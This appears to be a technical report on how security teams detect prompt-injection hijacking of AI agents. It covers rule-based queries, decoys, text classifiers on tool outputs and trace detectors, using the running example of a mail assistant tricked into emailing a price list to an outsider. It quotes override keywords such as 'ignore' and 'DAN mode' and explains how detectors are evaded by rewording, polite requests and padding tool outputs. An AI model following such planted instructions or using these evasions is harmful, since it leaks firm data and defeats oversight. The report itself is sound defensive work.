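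ATR has better evidence for scanning skills. In April 2026, version 2.0.0 scanned 96,096 skills from public registries and flagged 1.35% of them, or about 1,300. The project confirmed 751 of those as malware, so at least 57.7% of the alerts were correct. Nobody labelled the remaining skills, so the scan's recall is unknown. The result is still more useful than another score on a list of jailbreaks, because the scan covered real add-ons that people could have installed.

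### What the large platforms supply

Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, has ready-made rule templates for AI systems. Microsoft's *Enable AI-specific analytics rules for prompt injection detection* lists templates for prompt injection patterns, suspicious token use and unusual access to AI services. The templates read the AI telemetry that a customer has connected to Sentinel, but they produce no alerts until the customer turns them on and links them to the accounts its AI systems use.

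The token and access rules would probably miss the theft of the price list, because it takes only a few model calls and the assistant works under its usual account. A prompt injection template could help if Sentinel received the text of the email, but it would have the same rewording problem as the phrase rule.

Soto's *Using Splunk to Develop Local LLM MCP Mitre Atlas Detections* gives four example queries for Splunk. Soto ran attacks against a small model in a test lab and collected logs from Ollama, a program that runs models locally, and from an MCP server. The logs were plain text, so Soto wrote scripts to structure them. Ollama's logs usually don't contain prompts, so Soto had to install a particular version to get them.

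Soto's prompt injection query searches for words such as "ignore", "override" and "system", phrases such as "act as", and formatting that includes any square bracket or curly brace. It returns a result after a single match within ten minutes. Almost any log message containing program code would therefore match, as would a user's message that mentioned a computer system. The query is a reasonable way to explore lab data, but it would produce too many false positives for a SOC to keep using it for alerts.

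The two MCP queries search for long timeouts and closed connections, which could reveal an overloaded server. The mail assistant's theft would trigger neither query, because every tool call succeeds.

Elastic's *Update v8.19.27* adds a narrower and probably easier-to-use rule, which detects agents started from the command line with an option that bypasses permission checks. Sophos found Claude running with such an option on one computer, where it also listed stored credentials. Elastic's rule detects a dangerous setting, so an analyst can act on the alert even if nobody has attacked the agent yet.

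### Rules as code, with tests

Detection as code means treating rules like software. A team keeps them in a version control system, which records every change, and a colleague reviews each change before it goes live. Software runs the tests automatically and rejects any change that fails one.

For the mail assistant, the test cases can be recorded sessions with an expected result for each rule. This invented set includes cases that the team knows a rule will get wrong:

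| Recorded session | Phrase rule | Shell rule | Sequence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, with a stock phrase in the message | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| The same theft, reworded | Missed | No alert | Alert |
| Reworded message makes the assistant run a script | Missed | Alert | No alert |
| Theft caused by an old memory note, with no outside mail read | No alert | No alert | Missed |
| Summary of a newsletter that quotes the phrase | False alarm | No alert | No alert |
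| Employee reads a supplier's message and asks for the price list to be sent | No alert | No alert | False alarm |

Tests like these are especially valuable when someone adds an exclusion. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U describe a rule that looks for programs reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles sign-ins, because attackers steal passwords that way. In 2021 a maintainer added one filename to the rule's existing list of exceptions, and this one-line change stopped the rule from alerting on anything at that path. Additions to existing lists accounted for 31% of all the narrowing they measured. A reviewer can easily approve such a small change, but a test using a recorded attack would block it if the attack no longer triggered the rule.

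ATR builds tests into its format. An experimental rule needs at least one example that should match and one that shouldn't, and a stable rule needs five of each. These tests help catch mistakes, but the same person often writes the rule and the examples. In Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, Lin said that every rule in the evaluations with near-zero recall had passed its own tests.

A fast release can make the same weakness easy to miss. In May 2026, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent proposed four test cases for two newly published flaws in Semantic Kernel, the company's toolkit for building agents. ATR released rules 2 hours and 16 minutes later, but they matched only two of the test cases.

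Correct syntax is weak evidence that a detection rule works. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) had language models write Sigma rules, and several models produced valid files with poor detection logic. An analyst therefore still has to check and test each draft.

A more demanding test runs the rule on records from a staged attack. For *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) staged attacks on Linux computers and Microsoft cloud systems, then mixed the records with one to three days of harmless activity. AI agents had to write rules from published threat reports, and most of the score depended on whether the rules found the right events. The best of 16 model configurations scored 0.637 out of 1 overall. None of the attacks hijacked an agent, but a firm could test a rule for its mail assistant in the same way, by planting a message in a test mailbox and mixing the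 resulting records with a week of normal sessions.

### Rules written from simulated attacks

*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) automates turning a successful test attack into a draft rule. The method starts with a fixed list of attacks, each with a permanent identifier. When an attack succeeds against a test system, software looks up its category and fills in a prepared Sigma template. The rule includes a reference to the attack, so an analyst who receives an alert can see why the rule exists. The same finding always produces the same rule, which makes changes easy to review.

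Maiorano ran 17 attacks against a deliberately weak chatbot. Eight succeeded in the main run, and each of those produced a draft rule. The first rules for jailbreaks looked for phrases such as "DAN mode" and "developer mode". They passed a basic test on log lines built from their own keywords but matched none of 50 prompts from AdvBench.

AdvBench's prompts ask for harmful help directly, without the special phrases that jailbreaks use, which helps explain the zero. But an attacker who changes approach also presents the rules with a different kind of text. A keyword rule matches the examples its author had in mind, and a test built from those same examples can't show how little else it matches.

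Maiorano then added words such as "malware" and "phishing", and patterns for a verb followed by something harmful. In a simple test program, the new rules matched 30 of the 50 prompts. In a live SIEM, they matched only 15 and also flagged 2 of 26 harmless prompts. They matched 7 of 50 prompts from a second collection, HarmBench.

Much of the drop from 30 to 15 came from moving the rules into the SIEM. The test program ignored capitalization, while the SIEM treated "Ignore" and "ignore" as different words. The SIEM also rejected a symbol that marks the edge of a word, so Maiorano had to remove it. As a result, eight rules for web attacks stopped matching anything. They produced no false alarms on 50 harmless requests, so testing on those requests alone would not have revealed the failure.

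The revised rules have a more basic limit for agent hijacking because they look for harmful subjects in what a user asks. In a hijacking, the text comes from an outsider's message, and a request to email a price list contains no harmful subject. Maiorano's templates also don't produce sequence rules, and the paper leaves attacks that combine prompt injection with a later tool call to future work.

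The method could still help. A team could plant a message in a test mailbox, record what the assistant does and use the trace to draft a sequence rule. It would then need to test the rule on different planted messages, preferably written by someone who hadn't seen the rule.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake item that no legitimate task should need, such as a password for an account that does nothing, so any use of it deserves investigation. The rule only has to match the decoy's name or value, and the attacker can't avoid it by rewording the planted message.

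Decoys work best when ordinary users have no reason to touch them, and agents make that harder. A mail assistant searches far more messages than an employee would open. A coding agent may read every file in a folder to find one setting. Sophos' telemetry is the closest evidence of how often this might happen. It includes agents that decrypted browser data and listed the contents of Windows' credential store, which Sophos doesn't call malicious. A rule that fired whenever something read a decoy credential in that store would have fired on those agents too.

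An alert on the decoy's *use* should be much more precise. If someone tries to sign in with the false password, the agent or somebody who received its data has done more than read the decoy. The alert comes later, but an analyst will have fewer harmless explanations to rule out.

To help protect the price list, the firm could put a false customer record with a unique email address among its confidential files. Its systems would raise an alert if the address appeared in an outgoing message or received any mail. This would catch a hijacker who told the assistant to send everything it could find, but not one who asked only for the price list.

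A false credential is a safer decoy than a false price list because a normal answer never needs it. A false price list would match this attack more closely, but the assistant might find it while answering a real customer and quote the wrong prices. Labelling the file as a decoy would prevent that mistake, but a hijacked assistant could read the label too.

Sophos' data can suggest where decoys would cause false alarms, but it can't show how often a hijacked agent would take a decoy. A team can measure both on its own agents by counting how often normal sessions touch the decoy, then repeating the count with planted messages in a test mailbox.

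## How well do text classifiers find injected instructions in tool outputs?

The best small classifiers catch most of the injected instructions in simulated agents' tool outputs and rarely flag harmless outputs. Others flag harmless outputs so often that an agent could hardly work. Public benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing between them, because a classifier tends to work well only on text that resembles its training data.

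### From a tool output to a score

A text classifier is a small model that reads text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to be an attack. Developers train it on labelled examples instead of writing patterns by hand, as they would for a string rule. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports a time of 19 milliseconds per classification on a data-centre processor. The model reads at most 512 tokens at once, so the software around it has to split a long email into segments and score each one. Otherwise the model would not read an instruction near the end.

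The classifier sits between the tools and the agent. *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup in which Prompt Guard 2 scores every new tool output, and the software replaces any flagged output with a short notice that the data was omitted. *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment for testing agents, includes a detector that stops the agent instead. A security team can also let the output through and only record the score.

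A classifier flags an output as an attack when its score reaches a threshold, and 0.5 is a common default. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. At 0.5, the detector PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injections in one AgentDojo test and flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. With the threshold raised so that it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections.

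Detection rules can use the score only if developers write it to the agent's trace. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the name, value and label of an evaluation, which could hold the detector's name, score and verdict. Those fields are meant for grading a model's responses, for instance on relevance, so the SOC and the developers would need to agree on what they contain. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* describes a more suitable record, with a risk category, a severity, an optional score from 0.0 to 1.0 and the version of the policy that produced it. A sequence rule for the mail assistant could then require a high-scoring message, not just any outside message, before the email to a new recipient. Some platforms raise the alert themselves, such as Defender for Cloud, which Microsoft (2026) recommends and which alerts on suspicious tool outputs as the agent runs.

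The log should record the detector's score as well as its verdict, so the team can later work out how many alerts a different threshold would have produced. It should also record the detector's version, because a threshold chosen for one version may be useless for the next. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained the same classifier five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

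### Fifteen detectors on the same outputs

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text they would screen inside an agent. To get tool outputs that were definitely harmless, Liu used AgentDojo, which comes with the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran those calls directly, without a language model and with no attacks in the environment, and collected 339 outputs.

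To get injected outputs, Liu put one of AgentDojo's attacks into every place the environment allows, repeated the tool calls from the clean run and compared the outputs. Liu labelled outputs that had changed as injected and the rest as harmless. Three attacks produced 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones. Liu had first tried searching each output for the attack's text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats outputs, so the search labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless.

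Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and planted the text in product names because outside sellers write these on a marketplace. The third test used BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and programming answers. An agent might read such texts, but they aren't formatted as tool outputs.

The false-positive rates below use each detector's default threshold. For recall, Liu set the threshold separately in each test so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts. This slightly favors the detectors, because a SOC has to choose its threshold before it sees the traffic. The last two rows are general-purpose language models that Liu prompted as judges. A dash means Liu reports no figure for that set.

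| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
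| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
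| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

All the attacks were fixed in advance, so these recall figures are upper bounds, because real attackers can adapt to a detector.

PIGuard has the best recall on BIPIA, at 95.1%, but nearly the worst on AgentDojo, at 2.1%. It also flags a tool's harmless confirmation that a password has been updated, giving it a score of 1.00.

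False positives add up over a session. ProtectAI v2 flags 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, but if every flag stopped the task, it would stop 69.1% of the tasks. A task averages about 3.5 outputs, so if false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71%. A SOC that only logged the scores would lose no tasks, but it would still get at least one alert in 69.1% of harmless sessions.

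False alarms can do even more harm in a working agent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 60 tasks in which outside content includes useful instructions, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. An agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a detector, 10% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI's detector. Liu's harmless outputs seldom test whether detectors allow useful instructions, because the ones that detectors flagged contained no instructions. A mail assistant's inputs would test this, since business email is full of requests.

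In that experiment, Prompt Guard 2 did not lower the agent's completion rate when there was no attack. Under attack, the completion rate was 21% with the detector and 56% without it, because the software discarded each flagged output whole, including the information the agent needed. The detector reduced the attack success rate from 38% to 27%.

### How far a ranking carries over

Liu compares the rankings with Kendall's τ, a statistic unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. It is the share of detector pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

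- For recall on BIPIA and AgentDojo, τ is 0.01. The tests agree on about half the pairs, so knowing the better detector on BIPIA is no help in guessing the better one on AgentDojo.
- For recall on AgentDojo and τ-bench, τ is 0.28, or agreement on roughly 64% of pairs. With only fifteen detectors, this could easily be chance.
- For false-positive rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench, τ is 0.67, or agreement on roughly five pairs in six. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for this one.

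A detector that flags too many harmless outputs in one agent will therefore probably do so in another. But its false-positive rate on ordinary prose is a poor predictor of its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flags only 1.2% of business emails when they are plain text, but the mail assistant would receive them inside a structured record with field names, which can change the result considerably. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its recall barely changed. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose only to 3.0%, however, so it still wasn't a good detector for agents.

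### Does the training data explain the results?

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs shaped like those in their training data. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including whole emails and tables with attacks inserted. Liu scored PIGuard only on attacks from BIPIA's test half, none of which are in that data, so it hadn't memorised the answers. But the two halves have the same style and the same kinds of surrounding text. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 comparison from Mozilla.ai, recommended PIGuard after it caught 96% of BIPIA's email attacks and 94% of its table attacks. The harmless examples in that comparison were prompts from another collection, so it didn't measure how often PIGuard flags ordinary tool outputs.

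By contrast, Horizon-Labs's developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu checked the five training datasets most likely to contain attacks from the three tests and found none. Horizon-Labs still has the highest recall on both agent benchmarks.

PIGuard was no better at catching attacks in tool outputs when their wording was in its training data. That data includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts without a tool output around them. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with the other nine.

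This result fits Liu's explanation, but with only nine unfamiliar attacks, two or three that happened to be easy to spot could hide a real benefit from familiarity. The comparison suggests that familiar wording doesn't help much in an unfamiliar format, but it doesn't test whether a familiar format helps, which is the other half of the explanation. Horizon-Labs' success is weak evidence for that half because the model differs from PIGuard in size and design as well as training data. Sheltron's training data also included agent data, yet it catches only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 does better on AgentDojo, although Meta's model card doesn't mention agent data.

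Experiments that change only the training data are more convincing. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained one classifier design on synthetic prompts. It scored 100% when the test prompts were a random sample from the same pool. When the training data left out three types of attack, it scored 75.5% on a test whose attacks were mostly of those types, compared with 66.0% for labelling every prompt malicious. Adding 24 examples of two missing types raised the score on a related subset from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model had a comparable effect. So few examples were probably enough because they had the same form as the test cases, unlike PIGuard's short prompts.

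In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 collections of attacks and harmless text to test classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The chance that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless text was 0.996 when training and test data came from the same collections, but 0.912 when Fomin kept each test collection out of training. A separate classifier identified which collection a text came from 96.6% of the time. Many collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can score well by recognising the collection without learning much about attacks.

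Meta recommends retraining on a firm's own data, but this can go wrong in the same way. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 learned to detect attacks hidden in Wikipedia text after retraining, but its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. The rate on every other source stayed at or below 3%, so an overall average would have made the problem look much smaller. A team that retrained a detector on attacks planted in supplier emails could end up with one that also flags harmless supplier emails.

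### Injections that look like ordinary requests

Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model has a recall of 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate in a private test of direct jailbreaks. Liu's figures for the same model are 69.4%, 57.9% and 10.4%. Much of the difference probably comes from the model's intended scope, which Meta's card limits to text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. A planted message that never mentioned earlier instructions would fall outside that scope. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 language models, found that classifiers designed for chat safety transfer poorly to instructions planted in an agent's environment.

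The hardest injections to catch in BIPIA ask for an unrelated and often harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, catches 93% of these, Prompt Guard 1 catches 39%, and no other method in Liu's breakdown catches more than 20%. Sheltron catches 87% of injections that change how the agent answers the user's own question but only 16% of active code attacks. The Qwen judge catches 61% of active code attacks but just 1% of the injections that change the agent's answer.

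Liu gave each judge the user's request, which the classifiers lack, along with the tool output. The prompt asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. That is the right question for detecting the theft of the price list. However, the prompt also told the judges not to flag ordinary requests between people, so a planted message written as a supplier's polite request might well go unflagged. Without that instruction, a judge might flag many ordinary emails. Liu tried only one prompt, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

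The judges are also slower and more expensive than the classifiers, because each tool output needs a call to a model with seven or eight billion parameters. Giving a small classifier the user's request did not make it a good substitute for a judge. When Liu tried this with Sheltron, recall on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and the false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the model may not have been trained for it.

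### What a team should measure first

False positives are the easiest thing to measure, and measuring them requires no attacks. The team can run the detector over its own agents' tool outputs, in exactly the format the agents receive, and measure the share of outputs flagged and the share of sessions with at least one flag. It should measure each tool separately, because of results like the one on Wikipedia text. Real outputs may contain injections, so someone has to read the flagged ones before counting them as false positives.

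The sample of harmless outputs used to set the threshold has to be large. With 300 outputs, a 1% false-positive rate means three outputs, so a single odd email can move the threshold a long way. In Liu's results, a few high-scoring harmless outputs made the Llama judge's threshold so unstable that its recall of 55.3% on AgentDojo has a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. Horizon-Labs had no false positives on 339 outputs, but its true false-positive rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, an agent fleet that produced 10,000 outputs a day would generate nearly 100 false alerts a day, and whether that is acceptable depends on how rare hijackings are.

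To measure recall, the team can apply Liu's method to a frozen copy of a test mailbox, planting messages where outsiders could put them. The mailbox must be frozen because any newly arrived email would also change an output, and the comparison would label it as injected. The planted messages should include polite, plausible requests as well as obvious commands, and the team should keep the results for each kind separate.

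The team should set the threshold on one set of harmless outputs and measure the reported rates on another. It should also ask the vendor what the detector's training data contained, since a high benchmark score may only reflect training on similar examples. Liu found enough published information to check this for only two of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs.

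## Can a detector recognise a hijacked session by its actions, and how many alerts will be true?

Trace detectors catch most of the hijacked sessions in published tests, but where hijackings are rare, most of their alerts would be false. If attackers hijacked 10 of a firm's 10,000 daily sessions, one detector with a respectable test score would produce about 8 true alerts and 1,918 false ones a day. Detectors trained on one collection of sessions can also fail completely on another. A language model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request works better on unfamiliar collections, but most of its alerts would probably be false too.

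### Three ways to judge a trace

A trace detector reads the record of a session and scores how likely it is that someone hijacked the agent. Classifiers that scan tool outputs look for planted instructions, whereas a trace detector can also consider what the agent did next. Agents ignore many planted instructions, and a SOC would want to treat those sessions differently from one in which the agent sent the price list outside the firm.

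One approach is to train a model on labelled sessions, as *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) does. It writes out each step as text, with the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the tool's output. An existing text encoder turns this text into 768 numbers, and DriftNet adds four more that describe the arguments, such as whether they include an email address outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network then processes all the steps together. It classifies the session as a whole and labels each step as benign, hijacked, the point where the injected text arrived, or an injection that the agent resisted.

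In one training session, a banking agent looks up loan fees, and the tool's output includes a demand to send customer details to an outside "security audit" address. The arguments of that step are clean, but in the next step the agent adds the outside address as a beneficiary, and the address features change. If both steps were labelled correctly, an analyst would know which source to distrust and which action to reverse. On 1,722 test sessions, DriftNet caught 763 of 775 hijackings and found the exact entry point in 98.7% of the hijacked sessions.

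A detector can also learn what an agent normally does and flag departures from that baseline. This could catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but normal behaviour varies a lot. In an example from *TraceAegis* (2025), a medical agent helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may go to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis therefore looks for short runs of tool calls that stay the same across normal sessions, rather than requiring whole sessions to match.

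*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) bases its model of allowed behaviour largely on where each argument came from. A recipient's address, for example, might come from the user's request, from a trusted source such as the contact list, or from an incoming email. A classifier trained on earlier harmless and hijacked sessions allows each action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. For an ambiguous action, Agent-Sentry checks whether the sensitive values are familiar from harmless sessions and come from trusted sources. If the action is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request to produce the verdict. Agent-Sentry is designed to block actions, but a SOC could log the same verdicts as alerts.

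When the price list was stolen, the recipient's address came from an outsider's message, which Agent-Sentry would treat as a warning sign. But the address would have come from the same message if the employee had read the supplier's enquiry and typed "send him our prices". The language model would probably have to decide that case.

Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report where each value came from. It checks some of these reports against the text of earlier tool outputs, but a hijacked agent could still report a false source undetected. Source labels that the mail tool adds itself would be more trustworthy.

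Baselines also go out of date when a firm adds a tool or changes the agent's model. Updating them automatically is risky because an attacker may be able to teach a self-learning system that the attack is normal, as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) notes. If a firm adds unreviewed sessions to its baseline, any unnoticed hijacking among them is recorded as normal behaviour.

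A language model can also detect a hijacked session by itself, without any training on the firm's agents. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* gives a model the user's objective and the agent's actions, and has it look for signs that the agent is pursuing a different goal. It belongs to a set of open-source safeguards that Meta uses in production, although *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) called this part "still experimental". OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a similar check that runs before each tool call. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money to an unknown recipient, the check flags the call.

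For the mail assistant, this approach has the advantage of using the employee's request, which separates the theft from ordinary work. DriftNet doesn't receive the request as a separate input, though the agent's recorded reasoning may repeat it. A vague request would still make the theft hard for a language model to recognise, as it would for a human analyst.

### From the false-positive rate to precision

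A detector's precision in use depends on its recall, its false-positive rate and the attack rate. Call these R, F and A, and suppose a firm runs N sessions. Attackers hijack N × A of them, so the detector raises N × A × R true alerts. The other N × (1 − A) sessions are harmless and produce N × (1 − A) × F false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

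precision = A × R / (A × R + (1 − A) × F)

This is Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson applied to intrusion detection. He starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the many healthy people produce far more false positives than the few sick people produce true ones. People often overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

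Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which two intrusions account for 20. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alerts to be true. If its recall fell to 70% at the same false-positive rate, precision would still be about 58%. The false-positive rate therefore limits the detector here, since a large loss of recall reduces precision only slightly.

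The same calculation works for agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector with a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. Suppose a firm used it on 10,000 sessions a day, and attackers hijacked 10 of them:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 1,918 | 8,072 | 9,990 |
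| Total | 1,926 | 8,074 | 10,000 |

About 0.4% of the alerts would be true. At five minutes per alert, reviewing one day's queue would take 160 hours.

For half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate F would have to fall to A × R / (1 − A), which is 0.077% here. The detector could then flag only one harmless session in 1,300, about 250 times fewer than it does now. At its current false-positive rate, even perfect recall would raise precision only to 0.5%.

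Having half of all alerts be true is not an especially demanding target. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations, paper mills and other plants suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Some SOCs tolerate a much larger share of false alarms, but it would be odd to aim for that with a new detector.

The rate of 10 hijackings in 10,000 sessions is an assumption, since nobody has published a real one. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, the same detector would have a precision of 7.6%. Even at 10%, which would be a serious security failure in itself, its precision would be 31%.

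### What eleven evaluations left out

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or anomalous agents, including those of DriftNet and Agent-Sentry. In test sets that also included harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied that share to see how the detector would perform if attacks were rarer. Six didn't test the detector on data from a second source, and the other five did so only in part. Only one included attackers who adapted to the detector. The researchers found the eleven papers through targeted searches, so they may have missed better evaluations.

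Some of these papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It stays the same whether attackers hijack half of the sessions or one in a thousand. OpenAI reports an AUROC of 0.993 for its check with the default model, on 1,000 synthetic conversations of which half were attacks. The check ranked attacks above harmless conversations very well, but the precision figures from the same test would not hold at a realistic attack rate.

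Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on two benchmarks. The first, from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), contains 12,536 synthetic sessions for email, banking, web, coding and medical agents, generated with a Llama language model. The agent follows an injected instruction in 5,536 sessions and resists one in 1,500. Another 4,000 sessions are ordinary, and the remaining 1,500 are harmless but resemble attacks, such as one with a genuine security warning.

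The second benchmark consisted of 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones, all recorded in the simulated environment AgentDojo. Four of the five models used date from 2024 and the other from early 2025. A version of GPT-4o from May 2024 accounts for 81% of the hijacked sessions.

The detector in the worked case counts how often the agent calls each tool and adds ten features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps and the length of the tool outputs. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. Its AUROC on AgentDrift was 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was only 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. A neural network that uses the order of the tool calls did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238, though about three in four of its alerts would still be false.

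The harmless sessions in the test affected precision as much as the attack rate did. The detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of those that resembled attacks. Its precision at a 2% attack rate therefore depended on the mixture:

| Harmless sessions in the test | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 0.117 |
| 27% resemble attacks | 0.076 |
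| All resemble attacks | 0.039 |

A mail assistant in a finance department, where payment requests and fraud warnings arrive all day, might be closer to the bottom row than one that books meeting rooms. Language models also find this kind of session hard to classify. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used one to screen AgentDrift's labels and found that it misclassified the harmless lookalikes, so they also checked 1,200 sessions by hand.

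### Detectors that learn how the data was made

A simple detector that weighs the words and word pairs in the whole trace reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, with no false alerts on 825 harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues traced this result to the way the collection was generated. The token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary training sessions, 5% of the hijacked ones and none of the harmless lookalikes. Removing digits from the text barely changed the score, so the category must also be predictable from many other words.

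AgentDojo has a similar weakness, because five fixed attack strings appear in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and in none of its harmless ones. A rule that searched for those strings would have an AUROC of 0.998 but would be nearly useless against an attacker who used different words.

Detectors that don't use the text can also rely on accidental patterns in the data. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions have shorter tool outputs on average, and output length was the strongest feature in a detector that used only behaviour. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected output in each hijacked test session. Recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector with tool counts, and to zero for the neural network that uses tool order. They didn't test whether agents would still follow the injected instructions in the longer text. But an attacker controls the length of that text, so a detector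 shouldn't rely on it. In AgentDojo, hijacked sessions have slightly longer outputs, which suggests that the difference in AgentDrift has more to do with how the data was generated than with hijacking.

### When the agent gets new tools

A firm that trains a detector this month may connect its agents to a new customer database next month. Tool coverage is the share of tool calls under test that use a tool from the detector's training data. It measures how far that training still applies. If half of the agents' calls now go to the new database and the rest go to tools from the training data, coverage is 50%.

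Abbasi and colleagues lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools at test time. The detector that used only the ten behavioural features kept its AUROC of 0.830 because it didn't use tool names. The detector that also counted tools fell from 0.879 to 0.825 at 48% coverage and 0.787 at zero, so it did worse than the behavioural detector below about 50% coverage. The neural network that used tool order fell from 0.936, the best of the three, to 0.674, the worst.

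The main cause is that the detectors' training data contained no unknown tools. When every tool in a session is unknown, all the tool counts are zero. In a related test with entirely new tools, these zero counts pushed every session's score towards "attack". The neural network has a special input for unknown tools, but no training session used it, so its effect on the score was arbitrary.

The false-positive rate changed even more than the rankings did. For the neural network, it rose from 4.5% to 73.7% as coverage fell from 100% to zero. In the worked case, false alerts would rise from about 450 a day to more than 7,300.

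Hiding some tool names during training largely solves this, because the detector learns to work without them. A neural network trained this way still had an AUROC of 0.794 at zero coverage, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Hiding the names did not reduce its performance at full coverage.

Thresholds can fail even without unknown inputs. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet from its published description and trained it on four of AgentDrift's five domains at a time. The rebuilt detector ranked sessions from the omitted domain well, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.959, but the old threshold no longer suited the scores. The false-positive rate reached 10.6% on web sessions, compared with 0.1% in the standard test, and recall on banking sessions fell to 34.5%.

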